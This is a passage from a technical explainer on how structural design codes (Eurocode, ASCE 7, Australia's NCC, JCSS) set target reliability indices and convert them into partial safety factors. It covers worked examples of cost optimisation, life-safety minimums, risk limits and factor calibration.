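The new EN 1990 also adds a lowest consequence class, CC0, and a highest, CC4, and defines the classes so that they work for all types of structure. CC0 covers elements whose failure would do the least harm, such as partitions, suspended ceilings and roof coverings, and designers may use other rules for these instead of the Eurocodes. The standard now includes the load multiplier in its main table of partial factors, to make clear where it applies. It also explicitly requires robustness, which means that an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage. CEN assumes that most structures designed to the Eurocodes are robust enough without extra measures.

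### One year or 50 years?

Each Eurocode class has two target reliability indices, one for a one-year period and one for 50 years, which are supposed to describe the same level of safety. According to Holický, an engineer should arrive at a similar amount of reinforcement using a target of 4.7 with one-year loads as using a target of 3.8 with 50-year loads.

To convert between them, suppose that a structure has the same failure probability every year and that the years are independent. Its probability of surviving one year is Φ(β₁), so its probability of surviving n years is that number multiplied by itself n times:

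Φ(βₙ) = Φ(β₁)ⁿ.

For small probabilities, this is almost the same as multiplying the annual failure probability by n. A β of 4.7 means an annual failure probability of 0.0000013. Over 50 years, that becomes 0.000065, which corresponds to a β of 3.83, or 3.8 when rounded.

The other two pairs don't match as well. The formula converts an annual index of 4.2 to a 50-year index of 3.2, where the code lists 3.3, and 5.2 to 4.4, where the code lists 4.3. For CC3, the permitted failure probability over 50 years is about 86 times the permitted probability for one year. Fifty equally risky years carry at most 50 times the risk of one, however the years depend on each other, so the 50-year target for bridges and public buildings is slightly looser than the annual one.

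The bigger problem is the assumption that failures in different years are independent. Holický considers it fair when failure depends mainly on loads that change over time, such as wind, snow and traffic, because each winter, for example, brings a new snow load. It is a poor assumption for a concrete beam that mostly carries its own weight, because such a beam will probably fail in its first year or not at all.

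For such a beam, 50 years might amount to only ten independent trials. An annual β of 4.7 would then correspond to a 50-year β of 4.2. If nothing changed from year to year, the 50-year β would also be 4.7. So an annual β of 4.7 matches a 50-year β of 3.8 only if the years are independent, and otherwise the annual target is stricter. A beam that just met the 50-year target of 3.8 could have nearly all of its failure risk in the first year, when its failure probability would be about 55 times the annual target.

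The choice of period therefore matters, and experts have not settled it. In 2023, Vrouwenvelder listed "annual vs life time" first among questions for discussion. In *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, Meinen and Steenbergen compared both periods for a large number of structural elements designed to the Eurocode. They recommended first that EN 1990 switch to a one-year period.

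An annual target gives people the same protection however long a structure is meant to last. Design working lives range from 10 to 100 years, and Holický complains that the standards don't make clear which target applies to a ten-year structure, for example. A reliability index of 3.8 over those ten years means an annual failure probability of about 1 in 140,000. The same index over a bridge's 100-year life means about 1 in 1.4 million. Someone who used the ten-year structure every day would face ten times the annual risk of someone who used the bridge every day.

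There is also a case for considering a structure's lifetime when setting targets. An owner benefits from extra strength only while the structure is in use, so the same spending brings less benefit in a temporary building. The JCSS accounts for this by lowering its annual reliability targets for short-lived structures.

### The United States

American targets look much lower than European ones, partly because of the reference period. The American standard, ASCE 7-22, sets a β of 3.0 for ductile failures in Risk Category II, which covers most homes, shops and factories. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* pairs this with a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 per year. A β of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of 135 in 100,000, so the two figures agree only if the β covers 50 years and the probability covers one. The annual β is then about 4.0, and the permitted annual failure probability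 is about 23 times what the Eurocodes allow for an ordinary building.

The 3.0 is the National Bureau of Standards team's 1980 target for gravity loads. Those loads have since become the benchmark for all other loads except earthquakes, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?*

ASCE 7 sets reliability targets by risk category and by how far damage would spread, two factors that the Eurocode classes combine. In Risk Category III, the target annual failure probability is 1.25 in 100,000 for a member whose failure does not lead to widespread damage. The risk category reflects what the building is for and how serious its failure would be, while the spread of damage depends on how the designer arranges the structure. Two columns in the same school can therefore have different targets if the rest of the frame could stand without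 one but not without the other.

Earthquakes have a separate target, a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 per year. That is 16 times the figure for a Category III member under other loads, but the earthquake target is for collapse of the building, while the other figure is for failure of a single member, which engineers usually take to begin when the member first yields. More important buildings are given extra earthquake resistance through a multiplier, much like K_FI. The multiplier is 1.25 for Category III and 1.50 for Category IV, as STRUCTURE magazine's *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes* shows.

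According to ASCE, the 2022 edition added target tables for tsunamis and extraordinary loads, and a chapter on tornadoes. The tornado rules are mandatory only for Categories III and IV, so the great majority of buildings don't have to follow them.

### Australia

Australia's National Construction Code (NCC) sets minimum reliability indices (β), and some engineers have to show that their designs reach them. Most Australian designers follow the "Deemed-to-Satisfy" route, using the ordinary standards for steel, concrete, timber and masonry. A product outside those standards needs a "Performance Solution", which has to show that the product meets the code's general requirements.

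Australia's general requirement used to be vague. The Australian Building Codes Board's *NCC 2022 Volume One* (2022) required a structure to have "appropriate degrees of reliability". Engineers could demonstrate this with an optional verification method, whose annual target reliability indices were 4.3 for permanent loads, 4.0 for loads from occupancy, and 3.7 for wind, snow and earthquakes. For materials that creep (slowly deform under a constant load) as timber does, the target for permanent loads was 5.0.

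The 2025 edition made the indices part of the requirement. Ho (2026), in *National Construction Code 2025 Volume 1*, a talk for Victoria's building regulator, calls this "a deliberate move away from subjectivity". Victoria set 1 May 2026 as its adoption date, and engineers there can use the old approach for another 12 months. The ABCB had also proposed to stop accepting expert judgement for assessing structural Performance Solutions, according to its *PCD 2025 Improved robustness of performance solutions structural*.

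ABCB's *NCC 2025 Public Comment Draft* has these minimum annual indices:

| Loads | Importance Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity only | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Gravity plus others, such as wind | 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Gravity opposing others, such as wind uplift | 3.00 | 3.35 | 3.55 | 3.65 |

Level 1 includes farm sheds, Level 2 low-rise homes, and Level 3 halls where more than 300 people can gather. Level 4 is for buildings a community needs after a disaster. A hospital may be in Level 4 if it is the only one in the area, or in Level 3 if it is one of many. The permitted failure probability ranges from 1 in 700 per year for a shed under wind uplift to 1 in 117,000 for any building under gravity loads. The Board obtained the indices by averaging the reliability that its existing material standards provided.

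To make the results comparable, the Board prescribes the load models as well as the formula:

β = ln[(R/S) × √(C_S / C_R)] / √ln(C_R × C_S).

R and S are the mean resistance and mean load effect, and each C is one plus the square of the corresponding coefficient of variation. The formula is the lognormal counterpart of Köhler's, which applies to normal variables.

ABCB's *Improved Robustness of Performance Solutions* (2024) applies the draft method to a timber beam that spans 9 metres under the roof terrace of an office building. The beam's mean resistance is 480 kilonewton-metres, with a coefficient of variation of 15.2%. The permanent load and the people on the terrace together produce a mean load effect of 202 kilonewton-metres, with a coefficient of variation of 15.8%. The resulting β is 3.97, below the minimum of 4.30, so the beam fails the check. Under the permanent load alone, it passes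 easily with a β of 6.85. The beam needs about 7% more strength to pass under both loads. Making the 600-millimetre beam about 22 millimetres deeper would be enough, since bending strength rises with the square of the depth.

The beam also shows how much calculated reliability depends on the load models. The mean annual load from occupancy was 50% of the nominal value in the 2022 edition but is 35% in the draft. For the same beam and terrace, using the 2022 load models in the same formula lowers β from 3.97 to about 3.2 and raises the annual failure probability from 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 1,700.

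### Comparing the codes

Expressed per year, the targets for an ordinary building compare as follows:

| Code | Case | Annual β | Annual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCSS | Moderate consequences, normal cost of safety | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Eurocode | CC2 | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 |
| ASCE 7-22 | Risk Category II, ductile failure | 4.0 | 1 in 33,000 |
| NCC 2025 draft | Level 2, gravity loads | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |
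| NCC 2025 draft | Level 2, gravity plus wind | 3.7 | 1 in 9,200 |

The European target failure probability for an office is 23 times lower than the American one, but this ratio doesn't measure how much safer European offices are, because the codes assume different probability distributions. In the Australian beam example, changing the load model alone can alter the calculated failure probability 16-fold. The American and Australian targets also apply to individual members, whereas the JCSS's apply to the whole structural system, or to the failure mode or member that dominates it. Vrouwenvelder lists the choice between member and system targets as another open question.

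### Existing structures

All these targets are mainly for new structures, where extra safety may require only some additional steel. In an existing building, the same improvement can mean moving the occupants out, opening up the floors and propping the frame. The JCSS therefore recommends that the target for existing structures usually be lower. CEN gives the same reason in CEN/TS 17440, its 2020 specification for assessing existing structures, as quoted by Loebjinski and colleagues. The second generation of EN 1990 has a separate part on existing structures.

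If an engineer moves an ordinary building from the normal to the large cost-of-safety class in the JCSS table, its target reliability index drops from 4.2 to 3.3 and the permitted failure probability rises 50-fold. The people inside bear that extra risk, even though a collapse would be just as deadly as in a new building.

A lower reliability target allows smaller partial factors. For existing timber structures that carry variable loads, Loebjinski and colleagues propose dividing bending and compressive strength by 1.2 instead of the usual 1.3. This raises the calculated strength by about 8%, which may be enough to avoid reinforcing an old roof.

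Setting a target for historic buildings is harder. Strengthening them is expensive, which favours a lower target, but they cannot be replaced if they collapse, which favours a higher one. Holický includes historical and artistic value in the costs when calculating the best level of reliability, but acknowledges that this value is often difficult to express in money, and relies on expert judgement in those cases.

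Unlike designers, assessors can examine the actual structure. The JRC report covers how to update a calculated reliability with evidence from inspections, monitoring and proof loads. Suppose that engineers load the example beam until it carries a bending moment of 150, and it survives undamaged. This rules out a resistance below 150, so the beam's β rises from 3.2 to 3.5 and its failure probability falls by two-thirds, without any strengthening.

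## On what grounds is a target reliability chosen?

*Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008), a critical review, lists three grounds on which a committee can defend a target reliability index: matching earlier codes, weighing the cost of extra safety against the losses it prevents, and limiting the risk to human life. These grounds can lead to quite different targets for the same structure.

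### Matching accepted practice

The central targets in American and European codes came from calibration against older codes. The argument for this is that society has lived with the existing buildings, can afford them and has not demanded safer ones, so their reliability is probably about right.

Choosing a target is difficult because practice varies widely. *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, an appendix to a National Academies report on offshore wind turbines, gives calculated failure rates for buildings, bridges and dams of about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million per year. Society normally doesn't regulate risks below that range. Engineers believe that most of these structures are acceptably safe, but no one knows exactly what failure rate the public would accept.

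Calibration is also circular, because it justifies existing practice by a target taken from that practice. If the old code wasted material, a new code with the same average reliability will waste it too. Köhler gives calibration the more modest purpose of keeping the existing code's average reliability while reducing the differences in reliability between structures, as a recent study for the Eurocodes did.

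### Minimising expected cost

In *Optimization* (2000), Rüdiger Rackwitz of the Technical University of Munich proposed that codes instead be based on choosing the design with the lowest expected cost over time. Extra strength costs money today but makes a future failure less likely, and beyond some point it costs more than the expected losses it prevents.

The calculation has to assume something about what happens after a failure. Streicher and Rackwitz (2002), in *Structural optimization*, give separate formulas for structures that the owner abandons and those that the owner rebuilds. Society will usually still need a bridge after the old one collapses, so rebuilding is the natural assumption for infrastructure. In Köhler's version, the expected cost is

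E[C] = (C₀ + C₁p) + (C₀ + C₁p + H) × P(p)/γ + (C₀ + C₁p + D) × ω/γ.

The first term is the cost of building, the second the cost of failures, and the third the cost of replacing obsolete structures.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The design parameter, such as the strength of a beam |
| C₀ | The part of the construction cost that does not depend on p |
| C₁ | The cost of one more unit of p |
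| H | The loss from a failure beyond the cost of rebuilding, including damage, lost business and compensation for deaths |
| D | The cost of demolition |
| P(p) | The annual failure probability, which falls as p rises |
| γ | The annual interest rate after inflation |
| ω | The annual rate at which structures become obsolete, or 1/50 if they last 50 years on average |

Dividing a permanent yearly cost by the interest rate γ converts it to a lump sum today. At 3% interest, $100 in the bank pays $3 a year forever, so a permanent cost of $3 a year equals a cost of 3/0.03 = $100 today.

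At the lowest expected cost, a small change in p makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by γ gives

C₁ × (γ + ω + P) = −P′(p) × (C₀ + C₁p + H),

where −P′(p) is the amount by which the failure probability falls for each extra unit of p. Two simplifications help. The failure probability P is tiny compared with γ + ω, and the cost of strength, C₁p, is usually small compared with the fixed cost C₀. Without these terms, the condition becomes

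−P′(p) = C₁(γ + ω) / (C₀ + H).

The designer should therefore keep adding strength until the reduction in annual failure probability from each further addition falls to this ratio. The cost of demolition does not affect this result because it does not depend on p.

The beam from the first section can serve as an example. Its margin has a standard deviation of 25 kilonewton-metres, so 25 more units of strength raise β by one. Suppose that this costs $500, that a failure costs $1 million including rebuilding, that the interest rate is 3%, and that ω is 2%. The extra strength then costs 500 × (0.03 + 0.02) = $25 a year. For a normally distributed margin, the failure probability falls at a rate of φ(β) per unit of β, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The optimum is where

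φ(β) × 1,000,000 = 25,

which gives a β of 4.40. At a β of 4.0, more strength would reduce the expected loss at a rate of $134 a year per unit of β, well above its cost of $25. At 5.0 the rate would be only $1.50.

| Case | Cost of raising β by one | Cost of a failure | Optimal β | Annual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $500 | $1 million | 4.40 | 1 in 180,000 |
| Costly safety | $5,000 | $1 million | 3.84 | 1 in 16,000 |
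| Grave consequences | $500 | $10 million | 4.89 | 1 in 2 million |

The optimal failure probability rises about elevenfold if safety becomes ten times as expensive, and falls by about the same factor if failure does. Greater scatter also makes safety more expensive. If the margin's standard deviation were 50 instead of 25, raising β by one would take twice as much strength, and the optimal β would drop to 4.24. The interest rate matters less. If it were 5% instead of 3%, the optimal β would be 4.32.

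According to the National Academies, connections in American steel frames have a β of about 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the members they join. Fabrication accounts for most of the cost of a connection, so making it stronger costs little more. The extra strength also ensures that the member fails before the connection does.

Köhler points out that the optimum depends only on how fast the failure probability falls as p rises, not on its absolute level. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a serious human error brings the beam down, however strong it is. The beam would then be about 20 times as likely to fail, but its optimal strength would be the same, because more steel would not prevent those failures.

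### Problems with the optimum

The formula requires H, the cost of failure, which is hard to estimate. Köhler describes inferring it from existing codes by assuming that they are optimal on average. He calls this assumption strong but reasonable, since current codes are not so strict that they prevent necessary construction, and society seems to accept the remaining risk. But the reasoning is again circular. If existing beams have a β of 4.40, working backwards gives a failure cost of $1 million, and using that cost in the formula gives 4.40 again. The inferred cost is informative only if the committee applies it to other structures or has an independent estimate to compare it with.

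Errors in H have a fairly small effect on β. In the example, doubling the cost of a failure halves the permitted failure probability but raises the optimal β only from 4.40 to 4.55.

A second problem is that one class in the codes can cover structures with different optimal failure probabilities. In a JCSS course, Köhler describes setting a target as a game in which the code writer picks a β, chance determines the structure, a designer sizes it to meet the β, and chance determines whether it stands. A single target therefore has to suit every structure it might apply to. The JCSS class for moderate consequences, for example, includes structures whose total failure cost is two to five times the construction cost, so the optimal failure probability varies by a factor of about 2.5 within the class. The JCSS classes for the cost of safety are vaguer still, and Köhler finds it difficult to assign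 a structure to one.

Köhler defends coarse classes as consistent with the limited information a committee has, but would prefer a chart that lets engineers find the optimal β for their own cost ratio and uncertainties. A committee could also skip the target and choose the partial factors that minimise the total expected cost of all the structures the code covers. Most current codes are further from the optimum than the JCSS table is. Vrouwenvelder notes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that most regional and national codes do not explicitly consider the cost of safety.

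Finally, people disagree about whose costs to count. Private investors usually want a higher return than society does, so they give less weight to the cost of future failures, which lowers their optimal β. Vrouwenvelder, Holicky and colleagues (2001) add in *Risk Assessment and Risk Communication in Civil Engineering* that those who pay for safety are often not those who benefit. People who don't have to pay tend to want very strict rules, while those who do tend to want lenient ones.

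### A minimum level of safety for people

A purely economic optimum could be dangerous, because it would favour a weak structure if the building were cheap and its occupants' deaths cost the owner little. The JCSS says that optimisation works mainly when economic losses outweigh loss of life, injury and cultural damage. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, warn that the JCSS's cost-based targets do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. The 2015 edition of ISO 2394 adds minimum reliabilities based on their framework.

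The minimum rests on the marginal life-saving cost principle: society should pay for a safety measure if it saves lives at a price that society is willing, or able, to pay. Köhler calls this price the societal willingness to pay, or SWTP. If a failure would kill N_F people on average, the structure is acceptable only if

−P′(p) ≤ C₁(γ + ω) / (SWTP × N_F),

where γ is society's interest rate, even if the owner is a private company. When −P′(p) is larger than this, more strength would still save lives at an affordable price, so the designer has to add it.

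This has the same form as the condition for the optimum, with SWTP × N_F in place of the cost of a failure. The optimum therefore meets the minimum whenever

C₀ + H ≥ SWTP × N_F.

*Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* sets the target β to the larger of the economic optimum and the minimum β. Suppose that the SWTP is $2.8 million, roughly Köhler's figure for the United States. If failure of the example beam kills 0.1 people on average, SWTP × N_F is $280,000 and the minimum β is 4.10, so the target is the economic optimum of 4.40. If failure kills one person on average, the minimum rises to 4.63 and becomes the target.

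Rackwitz (2002), in *Risk acceptability and optimization*, expected optimal structures to be safer than the minimum almost always. That analysis counts a sum for each death in the cost of failure, as well as all material losses. The minimum matters most where material losses are small compared with the number of people at risk, as with the roof of a simple but crowded hall.

### The Life Quality Index

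The SWTP can come from the Life Quality Index, a measure that combines income and life expectancy. Rackwitz writes it as

L = g^q × e / q,

where g is the yearly income per person available for reducing risk, e is life expectancy at birth, and q reflects how people divide their time between work and leisure. If w is the fraction of life spent in paid work, q = w/(1 − w). Rackwitz uses a q of 0.19, which means that people spend about 16% of their lives at work. For g, Rackwitz takes the roughly 60% of national income that people spend privately.

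A safety measure takes some income and gives some life expectancy in return. It keeps the index from falling if

dg/g + (1/q) × de/e ≥ 0,

where dg and de are the changes in income and life expectancy. Since 1/q is about 5, a 1% increase in life expectancy is worth up to about 5% of available income.

The corresponding price of saving a life follows from Rackwitz's figures for an industrial country around 2000, which are an available income of $14,500 and an annual death rate of 1%. A measure that prevents one death a year among 100,000 people cuts the death rate by 0.1%. Rackwitz estimates that life expectancy, averaged over everyone alive and with later years counting for less, rises by a quarter of that percentage, or 0.025%. Dividing by 0.19 gives 0.13% of income, or about $19 per person per year. Together, the 100,000 people can therefore afford $1.9 million a year to prevent that one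 annual death.

Lind (2003), in *Three criteria of acceptable risk*, offers a simpler version based on time. A life-saving measure should give the community more years of healthy life than the years of work needed to pay for it. For example, a stricter code that takes 1,000 years of work to pay for should add more than 1,000 healthy years.

The value of q depends on the assumption that people work until another hour's pay is worth no more to them than another hour of free time. Many employees can't choose their hours freely, so q reflects their working arrangements as much as their preferences.

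### Should a code put a price on lives?

Many people object to this exercise because it puts a price on human life. Köhler replies that the SWTP describes what society can spend on small reductions in the risk to many people, none of whom can be identified in advance, and not the value of any particular person. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues make the practical argument that leaving deaths out of a cost calculation amounts to valuing them at zero. Rackwitz adds that overspending on one kind of safety can lead to more deaths, because the same money could have saved more people elsewhere.

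These replies justify using some figure, but there is little agreement on which one. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues list about €300,000 from calculations of lost earnings, €500,000 from British road safety, and €1.6 million from surveys of what people would pay. Medical procedures range from €2,000 to €300,000 per life saved. The result also depends on how rich the country is, as Köhler's figures show for an interest rate of 3%, using 2008 incomes adjusted for purchasing power:

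| Country | SWTP per life saved |
|---|---|
| Australia | $4.3 million |
| Norway | $3.5 million |
| United States | $2.8 million |
| Brazil | $710,000 |
| Mali | $48,000 |

For the example beam, with one expected death per failure and the same construction costs, the minimum β would be 4.63 in the United States and 3.64 in Mali, so the permitted failure probability would be about 70 times higher there. A defender of the method can argue that a poor country saves more lives by spending on clinics than on steel, but this argument is good only if the savings go to clinics.

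Discounting raises another ethical question. At an interest rate of 7.5%, preventing a $1 loss in 100 years is worth less than a tenth of a cent today, which Rackwitz considered unacceptable where lives are concerned. At 1.5%, it is worth about 23 cents. The optimisation requires some discounting, because otherwise the cost of endless rebuilding becomes infinite, though some philosophers and economists reject any discounting between generations. Rackwitz settled on rates of around 2%, close to long-term economic growth.

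### Limits on individual risk and on large accidents

Regulators can also limit risk to life without putting a price on life. An individual risk limit caps the annual probability that a particular person dies. For someone in a building, this probability is the chance of a failure multiplied by the chance that the failure kills that person.

According to Vrouwenvelder and colleagues, the highest annual risk that Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers tolerable is 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to industrial operations, and 1 in 100,000 for those exposed to the nuclear industry. Risks below the limit must still be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that they must be reduced until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the risk is low enough, further action may be unnecessary. People accept much higher risks when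 they choose them. An active rock climber who spends about two days a year climbing has an annual risk of about 1 in 500.

Structural targets usually satisfy these limits easily. If a collapse kills one occupant in ten, the Eurocode's annual target for an ordinary building, 1 in 770,000, gives each occupant a risk of about 1 in 7.7 million. The least strict JCSS target, 1 in 1,000, would give a risk of 1 in 10,000, which equals the British limit for the public.

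An individual limit ignores how many people die together. A stadium roof and a garden shed could pose the same risk to each person underneath, although one could kill thousands. Many countries therefore also use a societal limit, often drawn as an F–n curve, which restricts the annual probability of an accident that kills n or more people:

probability of n or more deaths < A / nᵏ.

The constant A sets the general level of risk, and k determines how quickly the permitted probability falls as accidents get larger. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues give a range of 0.001 to 1 for A and 1 to 2 for k. With an A of 0.1, the limits are:

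| Deaths in one accident | Limit if k = 1 | Limit if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A k above 1 means that society dislikes one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each. The partial collapse of Ronan Point, a London tower block, killed five people in 1968 and led to changes in building codes and in attitudes to high-rise living. A road accident with five deaths seldom gets more than brief national attention. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues give better reasons for a high k than this difference in reaction, which could be mere overreaction. Protecting many people at once costs less per person, and a community can carry on after losing 1% of its members but may not survive losing half.

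Two activities can both just meet the limit even though one causes far more deaths on average. If k is 1 and A is 0.1, an activity with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing exactly 100 people just meets the limit and causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year. A second activity that follows the curve exactly, up to a maximum of 5,000 deaths, also just meets the limit but causes an average of about 0.9 deaths a year. Without a maximum, its average would be infinite.

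The result also depends on whether the limit applies to a single building or to a whole country. If a country allows a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a hall collapse that kills at least 100 people, and has 1,000 equally safe halls of that size, each hall's annual failure probability must be no more than about 1 in a million. A larger country with more halls would have to make each one safer, unless it raised A.

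Structural codes focus on the total number of people who could die, according to Vrouwenvelder, and in some cases a national limit on individual risk would be stricter. Faber (2023) notes that other industries count deaths per kilometre travelled, per working hour or per year, which makes it hard to check whether society protects people consistently.

### Does β ignore how bad a failure is?

β counts how often a structure passes its limit state, but not by how much. A load that exceeds a beam's strength by 1% counts as a failure, as does one that exceeds it by 100%.

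Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, propose a second index that accounts for the severity of failure. They start from the expected failure deficit, the average amount by which strength falls short of load when a failure occurs. To demonstrate it, they simulated two structures a million times each. Both had a failure probability of about 1 in 100 and a β of 2.33, but the average shortfall was 2.08 units for the structure that faced rare extreme loads and 1.01 for the other.

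Dividing the shortfall by the standard deviation of the margin then gives 1.42 and 0.73. The severity-aware index is the β of a normally distributed margin with the same ratio. If the margin is itself normal, the index equals the usual β.

The comparison shows a real gap in β, but the new index would make an awkward target. The equation gives the milder structure an index of only about 0.2, even though its strength and load follow distributions that engineers use routinely. The other structure has no index, because a normal margin with a positive β cannot produce a result above 0.80. Leblouba and colleagues treat a missing index as a warning sign of extreme loads. The index also does not measure how often failures happen, so a structure that fails frequently but only slightly would score well. The researchers therefore present it as a complement to β.

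A shortfall in strength is also different from harm, since a small shortfall can bring down a roof, and an empty barn can collapse completely without hurting anyone. Rackwitz's optimisation includes harm through H, for which it needs only the average loss per failure. Rare but very severe failures therefore count as long as the estimate of H includes them.

### Material and carbon

Making structures safer also harms the environment. Köhler (2024), in *Sustainability potential of safe structures*, attributes more than 20% of the world's human-caused greenhouse gas emissions to construction, and argues that codes do not account for the material they could save. Because engineers apply the same rules to so many structures, even a small change in them would have a large effect.

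Köhler compared 77 Eurocode designs for steel floor beams with designs that minimised expected cost, including a price for carbon and compensation for deaths. The optimised beams used about 7% less steel on average, and at most about 11% less. But some needed more steel than the Eurocode required where the weight of people and furniture dominated the load. A modest reduction in the load model's assumed uncertainty was enough to raise the average saving to about 12%.

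Most of these savings did not require a lower target. The optimised beams had annual indices between 4.6 and 5.0, close to or above the Eurocode target of 4.7, whereas many of the Eurocode designs exceeded it by a wide margin. Lowering the target would save little material for the added risk. In the earlier beam example, a very high carbon price might double the price of strength, which would reduce the optimal strength by less than 2% and double the failure probability. Cutting the strength by 7% would raise the failure probability about 16-fold. Saving carbon is therefore a much stronger reason to remove excess reliability where a code provides it unevenly than to accept less safety everywhere. Köhler suggests that countries could start with the values they already set in their national annexes.

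## How is a target turned into partial factors?

An engineer who designs with fixed partial factors can't use a target reliability index such as 3.8 until somebody has converted it into those factors. Committees can do this in two ways. The design value method derives one factor at a time from the scatter of a single load or material. It takes a few lines of arithmetic and shows what contributes to each factor. Code calibration adjusts all the factors together until a set of typical structures comes as close as possible to the target. This usually requires a computer and shows how well the factors work together.

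*Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) reports that the factors in current European and North American standards commonly come partly from prescribed fractiles, as in the design value method, and partly from matching older rules that had worked for years.

### The design value method

The example beam's partial factors came from its own most probable failure point. The Eurocodes' standard sensitivity factors, 0.8 for strength and −0.7 for the main load, remove the need to find that point for each structure. With the 50-year target of 3.8, the design values always lie at the same fractiles:

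strength: Φ(−0.8 × 3.8) = Φ(−3.04) = 0.0012, or about 0.1%

load: Φ(−0.7 × 3.8) = Φ(−2.66) = 0.0039, or about 0.4%.

About one specimen in 850 is weaker than the design strength, and the largest load in 50 years has about a 1 in 256 chance of exceeding the design load. A timber committee therefore only needs to know how the strength of timber varies. It finds the strength at the 0.1% fractile and divides the characteristic strength by it to get the partial factor. Jacinto, Santos and Neves (2020), in *Calibration of partial safety factors using FORM*, give formulas for the common distributions. (FORM, the first-order reliability method, is the standard technique for finding the most probable failure point.)

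Multiplying 0.0012 by 0.0039 gives about 1 in 216,000, whereas a β of 3.8 means a failure probability of 1 in 14,000. The failure probability is higher because the structure can also fail in other ways, for example if it is only slightly weak but the load is far above its design value.

### When the standard sensitivity factors are safe

The squares of the true sensitivity factors add up to one, but 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13. The standard values are therefore slightly cautious when engineers use them together. Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, explains that this surplus lets one pair of numbers serve many structures. For a strength and a load that both follow normal distributions, the β that a design actually reaches is

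β = 3.8 × (0.8 α_R + 0.7 α_E),

where α_R and α_E are the true sensitivity factors, both taken as positive. They depend on the ratio of the load effect's standard deviation, σ_E, to the strength's, σ_R.

| σ_E / σ_R | β reached | Failure probability relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3.4 | 4.3 times |
| 0.39 | 3.8 | Equal |
| 0.88 | 4.0 | 0.4 times |
| 1.8 | 3.8 | Equal |
| 7.6 | 3.0 | 17 times |

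The design meets the target as long as the ratio is between about 0.39 and 1.8. The example beam, with a ratio of 0.75, and Köhler's metal rod, with 1.3, are both inside this range. CEN permits the standard values over a much wider range, from 0.16 to 7.6, and so accepts some loss of reliability at the ends. Beyond those limits, engineers must use a sensitivity factor of 1.0 for the variable with the larger standard deviation and 0.4 for the other. As a result, the design's β jumps from 3.0 to nearly 4.0 as the ratio passes 7.6.

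Many checks involve more than one load or material. In these checks, engineers multiply the standard sensitivity factor of each less important variable by 0.4, which gives 0.32 for strengths and −0.28 for loads. Jacinto and colleagues add that β and the load distribution must use the same reference period. If β refers to 50 years, the load distribution must describe the largest load in 50 years, not in one year.

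### A factor for strength

Engineers usually describe strength with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the strength follows a normal distribution, so that the strength can never be negative. For a material with a coefficient of variation V and a characteristic value at the 5% fractile, the partial factor is

γ = exp[(0.8 × 3.8 − 1.645) × √ln(1 + V²)].

With a V of 15%, the square root is 0.149 and the factor is exp(1.395 × 0.149) = 1.23. If the material's mean strength is 100, its characteristic strength is 77 and its design strength is 63. Most of the reduction therefore comes from using the characteristic strength instead of the mean, and the factor accounts for the rest.

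The partial factor depends on the assumed distribution. For the same 15% variation, Jacinto and colleagues calculate a factor of 1.38 with a normal distribution and 1.61 with a Weibull distribution, which has a heavier lower tail and sometimes suits brittle materials. With only 5% variation, the three distributions give 1.07, 1.08 and 1.16. A committee therefore needs to specify the distribution more carefully for a variable material than for a uniform one such as steel.

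The factor of 1.23 covers only the material, so it is multiplied by a separate component for the resistance model. If the model is right on average with a scatter of 10%, this component is 1.13 and the combined factor is 1.39. If the model tends to underestimate strength, the component can be below one.

### A factor for permanent load

For a permanent load with a normal distribution and a characteristic value equal to its mean, the factor is simply

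γ = 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × V.

A coefficient of variation (V) of 10% gives a partial factor of 1.27. CEN recommends multiplying this by a further 1.05 to 1.15 to allow for uncertainty in the load-effect model. Using 1.05 raises the factor to 1.33, close to the Eurocode's 1.35.

A 10% variation is high for some materials, though. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) gives the variation in self-weight as 10% for timber, 5% for concrete and 2.5% for steel. With the same model allowance, concrete would need a factor of only 1.19 and steel 1.12. The Eurocode's single value therefore suits timber but is higher than concrete and steel need.

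### A factor for variable load

Snow, wind and the weight of people and furniture vary much more. Suppose that the largest load in 50 years follows a Gumbel distribution with a V of 20%. The value at any probability p of not being exceeded is

x = mean × [1 − 0.78 V × (0.577 + ln(−ln p))].

The design value has a p of 0.9961, which gives 1.774 times the mean. The characteristic value has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, so its p over 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364, which gives 0.908 times the mean. The factor is therefore

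γ = 1.774 / 0.908 = 1.95.

The factor is so large because the characteristic value is low for a 50-year period. It has a 2% chance of being exceeded each year, and so a 64% chance of being exceeded at least once in 50 years. If the characteristic value had only a 5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, the factor for the same structure would be 1.29.

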